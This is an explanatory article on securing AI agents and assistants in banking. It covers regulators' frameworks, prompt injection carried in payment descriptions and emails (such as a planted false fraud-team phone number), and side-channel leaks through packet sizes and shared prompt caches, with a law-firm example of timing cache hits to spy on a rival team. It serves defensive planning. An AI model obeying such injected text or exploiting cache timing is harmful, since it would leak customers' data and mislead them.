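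Most banks allow read-only access for outside tools or are moving towards it, according to Mills. This stops an agent from transferring money but not from leaking what it reads. Transaction records include payment descriptions written by strangers, and the test attack on Bunq's assistant worked through these descriptions. If the agent can also open web pages, it has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". Another company runs the agent, so the bank can't remove the agent's other tools or pad the traffic between the agent and its model.

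Customers still have good reasons to want such agents, which could compare fees or move idle cash to an account that pays more interest. Business Today points out that these transfers would cost banks some of their cheapest funding, so banks have a commercial motive for blocking agents as well as a security concern. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents* quotes Wurster as saying "we want to have control over authentication and the experience". A bank can justify controlling authentication on security grounds, but controlling the customer's experience also protects its business.

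A safer form of access would not require the customer to share a password. The customer would log in at the bank and choose what the agent may do, such as view one account and pay existing bills up to $200 a month. The bank would then issue the agent a separate credential. The bank could recognise the agent's requests, enforce the limit and cancel the credential without locking the customer out.

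Parts of this arrangement already exist. EU payment law lets customers authorise licensed companies to read their payment accounts or start payments, and these companies must identify themselves to the bank. In the United States, Meta's assistant Muse connects to accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data between banks and apps. Mother Jones reports that some users give Plaid their bank login, while others authorise it through the bank's own portal, which keeps the password between the customer and the bank.

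Schwab's planned connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. As IBTimes UK explains, MCP does not make a connection read-only. Schwab has to enforce read-only access through the permissions it grants.

Even with better credentials, responsibility for a loss would depend on the circumstances, the contracts and the law. A customer who lets an assistant review their spending has not approved every transfer it might later make. A monthly limit would at least reduce the sum in dispute.

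### Binding rules

The legal duties most relevant to side channels are general duties to keep information confidential. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires them to protect the confidentiality of data at rest, in use and in transit. It also sets terms for their contracts with technology suppliers, including the bank's right to inspect and audit any supplier that supports a critical or important function.

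The Australian banking supervisor's standard CPS 234 requires a bank's information security to match the threats it faces, including when a supplier manages the information. US banks must safeguard customer information under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The Bank of England's rules focus on continuity. Banks must identify their important services and be able to keep disruption within limits they have set, so a bank that relies on an agent for such a service needs a plan for running it without the agent.

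None of these laws and standards mentions side channels, but their wording is broad enough to cover such attacks, because customer information is not fully confidential if an observer can infer it from packet sizes. How a supervisor would apply the rules to such a leak is less certain. CPS 234, for example, requires a bank to report a material security incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, but a bank would normally never become aware that someone had recorded its encrypted traffic.

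### Supervisory guidance

Guidance tells a bank how its supervisor is likely to judge it. In April 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on model risk jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new version, OCC (2026), replaced earlier documents, including a 2011 bulletin. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to a sentence quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

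The OCC filled part of this gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the framework is not limited to systems cleverer than people. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator.

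The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. OCC (2026) gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The framework groups 16 topics under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

The OCC's framework creates no new duties. Mayer Brown notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). But Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that examiners may refer to the framework during inspections, which gives banks a reason to know what is in it.

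Several of its topics match the controls that banks have reported. Jones Day mentions limits on an agent's permitted uses, kill switches and defences against prompt injection. Steptoe adds a test of human oversight, which is whether the people responsible have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the OCC identifies the AI-specific threats as prompt injection, data and model poisoning, model extraction and leakage of sensitive information. Side channels are not listed separately, although leakage of sensitive information could include them.

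The framework's illustrative risk tiers could lead a bank to overlook a side channel. The lowest of the four tiers is for systems that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, as Jones Day explains. An assistant that answers compliance officers' general questions about money-laundering law might belong there. Yet its traffic could reveal that the conversation is about money laundering, the topic Microsoft's attack was trained to detect. A bank that uses these tiers therefore needs to ask separately whether the subject of a conversation is itself sensitive.

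In *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, recommends similar controls for agents: short-lived credentials, lists of permitted tools, approval for high-impact actions, logs of what agents do and regular reviews of their access. These measures mainly limit and record an agent's actions.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a guide to outsourcing cloud services in 2025. The guide explains how the ECB understands DORA's requirements and is not itself binding. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that cover generative AI and agents. The Authority's guidelines are not legally binding, but it can consider a bank's compliance with them when assessing the bank.

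Supervisors also influence banks through questions and private meetings. Three people told Reuters in October 2026 that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to Khaleej Times. US regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they used agents in cyber defence. Banks' answers about foreign technology may show who could see their prompts, but even a trusted provider can leak information through an unpadded stream.

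### Voluntary frameworks

Industry bodies can give more technical detail because banks are free to ignore advice that does not fit. FINOS's catalogue of AI risks includes prompt injection and the leakage of data to an outside model provider. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, published a series of papers on AI in 2024, including one on assessing suppliers of generative AI. A bank can make parts of this advice binding on a supplier by putting them in a contract.

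The clearest reference to side channels in the strict sense comes from outside banking supervision. The US standards institute NIST defines the term in its 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning, which is also voluntary. A bank's security team could use this definition to make "leakage of sensitive information" more specific in its risk register. Otherwise, the team might test whether a model repeats confidential text but never examine the network packets that carry its answers.

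### An assistant that reads customers' email

Suppose a bank's customer-service staff use an assistant that runs on an outside provider's servers. It reads 5,000 emails a day, and for each one it looks up the customer's account records and drafts a reply for an employee to check.

An attacker could email a bank's AI assistant with a hidden instruction to include another customer's balance in the reply. The bank can block this by letting the assistant open only one customer's records for each email. The bank should not identify the customer by the sender's address, because addresses are easy to forge. Instead, the assistant could look up records only for messages sent through the bank's app, where the customer has already logged in, and answer ordinary email without using account details.

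The right customer's records can still contain text from strangers, such as payment descriptions. An attacker's description might make the assistant put a false telephone number for the bank's fraud team in its draft reply. The employee could miss the false number if the rest of the reply is sensible. Ordinary software could remove every telephone number and link from the draft, then insert the correct ones from a list that the assistant cannot edit.

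The traffic also needs protection on two connections, one between the provider and the bank and the other between the bank and its employee. Turning streaming off would cause employees little inconvenience because the assistant can write the draft before anyone opens the email. At 20 milliseconds a token, a 300-token reply takes six seconds to generate. It would be roughly 1,350 characters long, so padding each finished reply to 4 kilobytes would make most replies the same size. An observer could still estimate a reply's length from the response time.

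The bank then has to consider the cache, which all its customers share if the provider separates caches only by account. Customers cannot time this assistant's answers, because an employee approves each reply before they receive it. An employee who can send their own prompts might be able to time them. If the bank used the same setup behind a public chatbot, any customer could try.

The bank could prevent this by having the provider keep a separate cache for each customer. The server would then have to process the assistant's standing instructions again for every customer. If the instructions are 2,000 tokens long and the server processes 10,000 tokens a second, this adds 0.2 seconds per email, or about 17 minutes of processing a day for 5,000 emails. For each email, that is a small delay for users who are not waiting for an immediate answer.

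### Which controls address which attacker

The table matches the controls for this assistant to the four attacker positions.

| Attacker | Controls that reduce the risk | Who must apply them | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone watching the network | No streaming, or padding to a fixed size and larger groups of tokens | The provider on its connection to the bank, and the bank on its connection to staff | Response times, the number of requests and the identity of the service |
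| Another tenant | A separate cache for each customer, or servers reserved for the bank | The provider, with the bank passing on which customer each request concerns | Leaks between people whose requests carry the same identifier |
| A program on the same machine | A dedicated machine with few other programs, and software whose memory access does not depend on the text | The provider, or the bank if it hosts the model | Administrators, intruders on the machine and people with physical access |
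| The author of outside content | Access to one customer's records, fixed recipients, human approval for payments and a log the agent cannot change | Mainly the bank | Misleading drafts, and harmful actions that the rules allow |

The provider has to build most of the protection in the first three rows, but the bank must switch it on and use it correctly. The bank has more direct control over the last row because it decides which records and tools the assistant can use. Most of the changes Reuters reported also belong in that row. Stronger separation from other technology may help in the third row if it covers the machine the model runs on as well as the systems the agent can log in to.

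Reserving servers for the bank helps protect it against other tenants and strangers' programs. It does not hide packet sizes, and the bank's own users can still share a cache. If a provider offers "private" capacity, the bank should find out whether "private" refers to the network connection, the servers or only the account.

### Questions for the provider

The larger a bank's internal AI platform, the more carefully the bank needs to ask about cache sharing. JPMorgan's internal platform, LLM Suite, supports 1,000 business applications (Holland, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans*). If a platform like this sent all its requests through one account, a provider that separates caches by account would treat the marketing department and the merger team as the same tenant.

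On streaming, a bank could ask:

- Can we turn streaming off for some applications and leave it on for others?
- If it stays on, how many tokens does each packet carry, and does that number vary with the text?
- Do you use speculative decoding or multi-token prediction, and can we switch it off?

The second question matters because a group size that varies with the text is itself a leak.

On padding:

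- Do you pad each packet to a fixed size or add a random amount?
- Is padding on by default, and can one of our developers turn it off?
- Which connections does it cover?

A developer may disable padding to save bandwidth and not tell the security team. The answer to the last question also shows the bank any part of the route that it has to pad itself.

On cache isolation:

- Do you separate caches by organisation, account, workspace or user?
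- Can we assign a separate cache to each of our customers, and what would that cost?
- How long do you keep cached text, and can we turn caching off for particular requests?
- Do you ever reuse a whole answer because a new question resembles an old one?
- Do you watch for accounts that send many different endings to the same opening text?

On dedicated capacity:

- Do other customers' requests run on our servers, graphics cards or memory controllers?
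- If we pay for reserved capacity, do our requests ever overflow to shared machines when demand is high?
- Who can run other programs on the machines, including your own staff?

Reserved servers would protect a bank less if the provider moved confidential requests to shared servers whenever demand rose. This overflow matters because the bank may be busiest on the same days as other customers.

A bank needs these answers in its contract, because a provider can change how it serves a model without changing the model's name. National Law Review reports that the OCC's framework covers changes to a supplier's AI functions and notice of incidents. The bank should also require notice when researchers tell the provider about a weakness, because side-channel eavesdropping leaves no trace for the provider to report as an incident. Microsoft began telling providers about Whisper Leak about five months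 before it published the attack, and a bank could have turned streaming off in that time if its provider had warned it.

A small bank may be unable to negotiate such terms with a large provider. It can still record its own traffic and run a timing test between two user accounts. If it cannot get a separate cache, it can turn caching off where the provider allows it, or keep sensitive subjects out of that service. The law firms' advice on contracts also has limits, because an audit right is of little use unless someone at the bank knows how to look for these leaks.

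### The same problem in a law firm

A law firm might have two teams advising rival bidders for the same company. Its internal rules stop each team from opening the other's files. But if both teams use one assistant through the same account, their requests may share a cache.

Suppose a lawyer on one team wants to know whether the rival bidder is talking to a particular lender. The lawyer gives the assistant the lender's public annual report and times how long the answer takes to start. An unusually fast start would suggest that someone else at the firm had recently asked about that report, and the lawyer would have good reason to suspect the other team. Prefix caching requires prompts to begin with the same text, and both teams' prompts begin with the same standing instructions. The signal would be strongest if the assistant placed the whole report immediately after those instructions, before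 either lawyer's question.

Document permissions would not prevent this, because the report is public and the lawyer is entitled to read it. Separate caches for each lawyer would work, but colleagues on the same deal would lose the speed gained by sharing cached documents. The firm could instead keep one cache for each client matter, and the assistant could take the matter number from the firm's records rather than from the lawyer's request. An investment bank could use the same arrangement for teams that advise competing clients.
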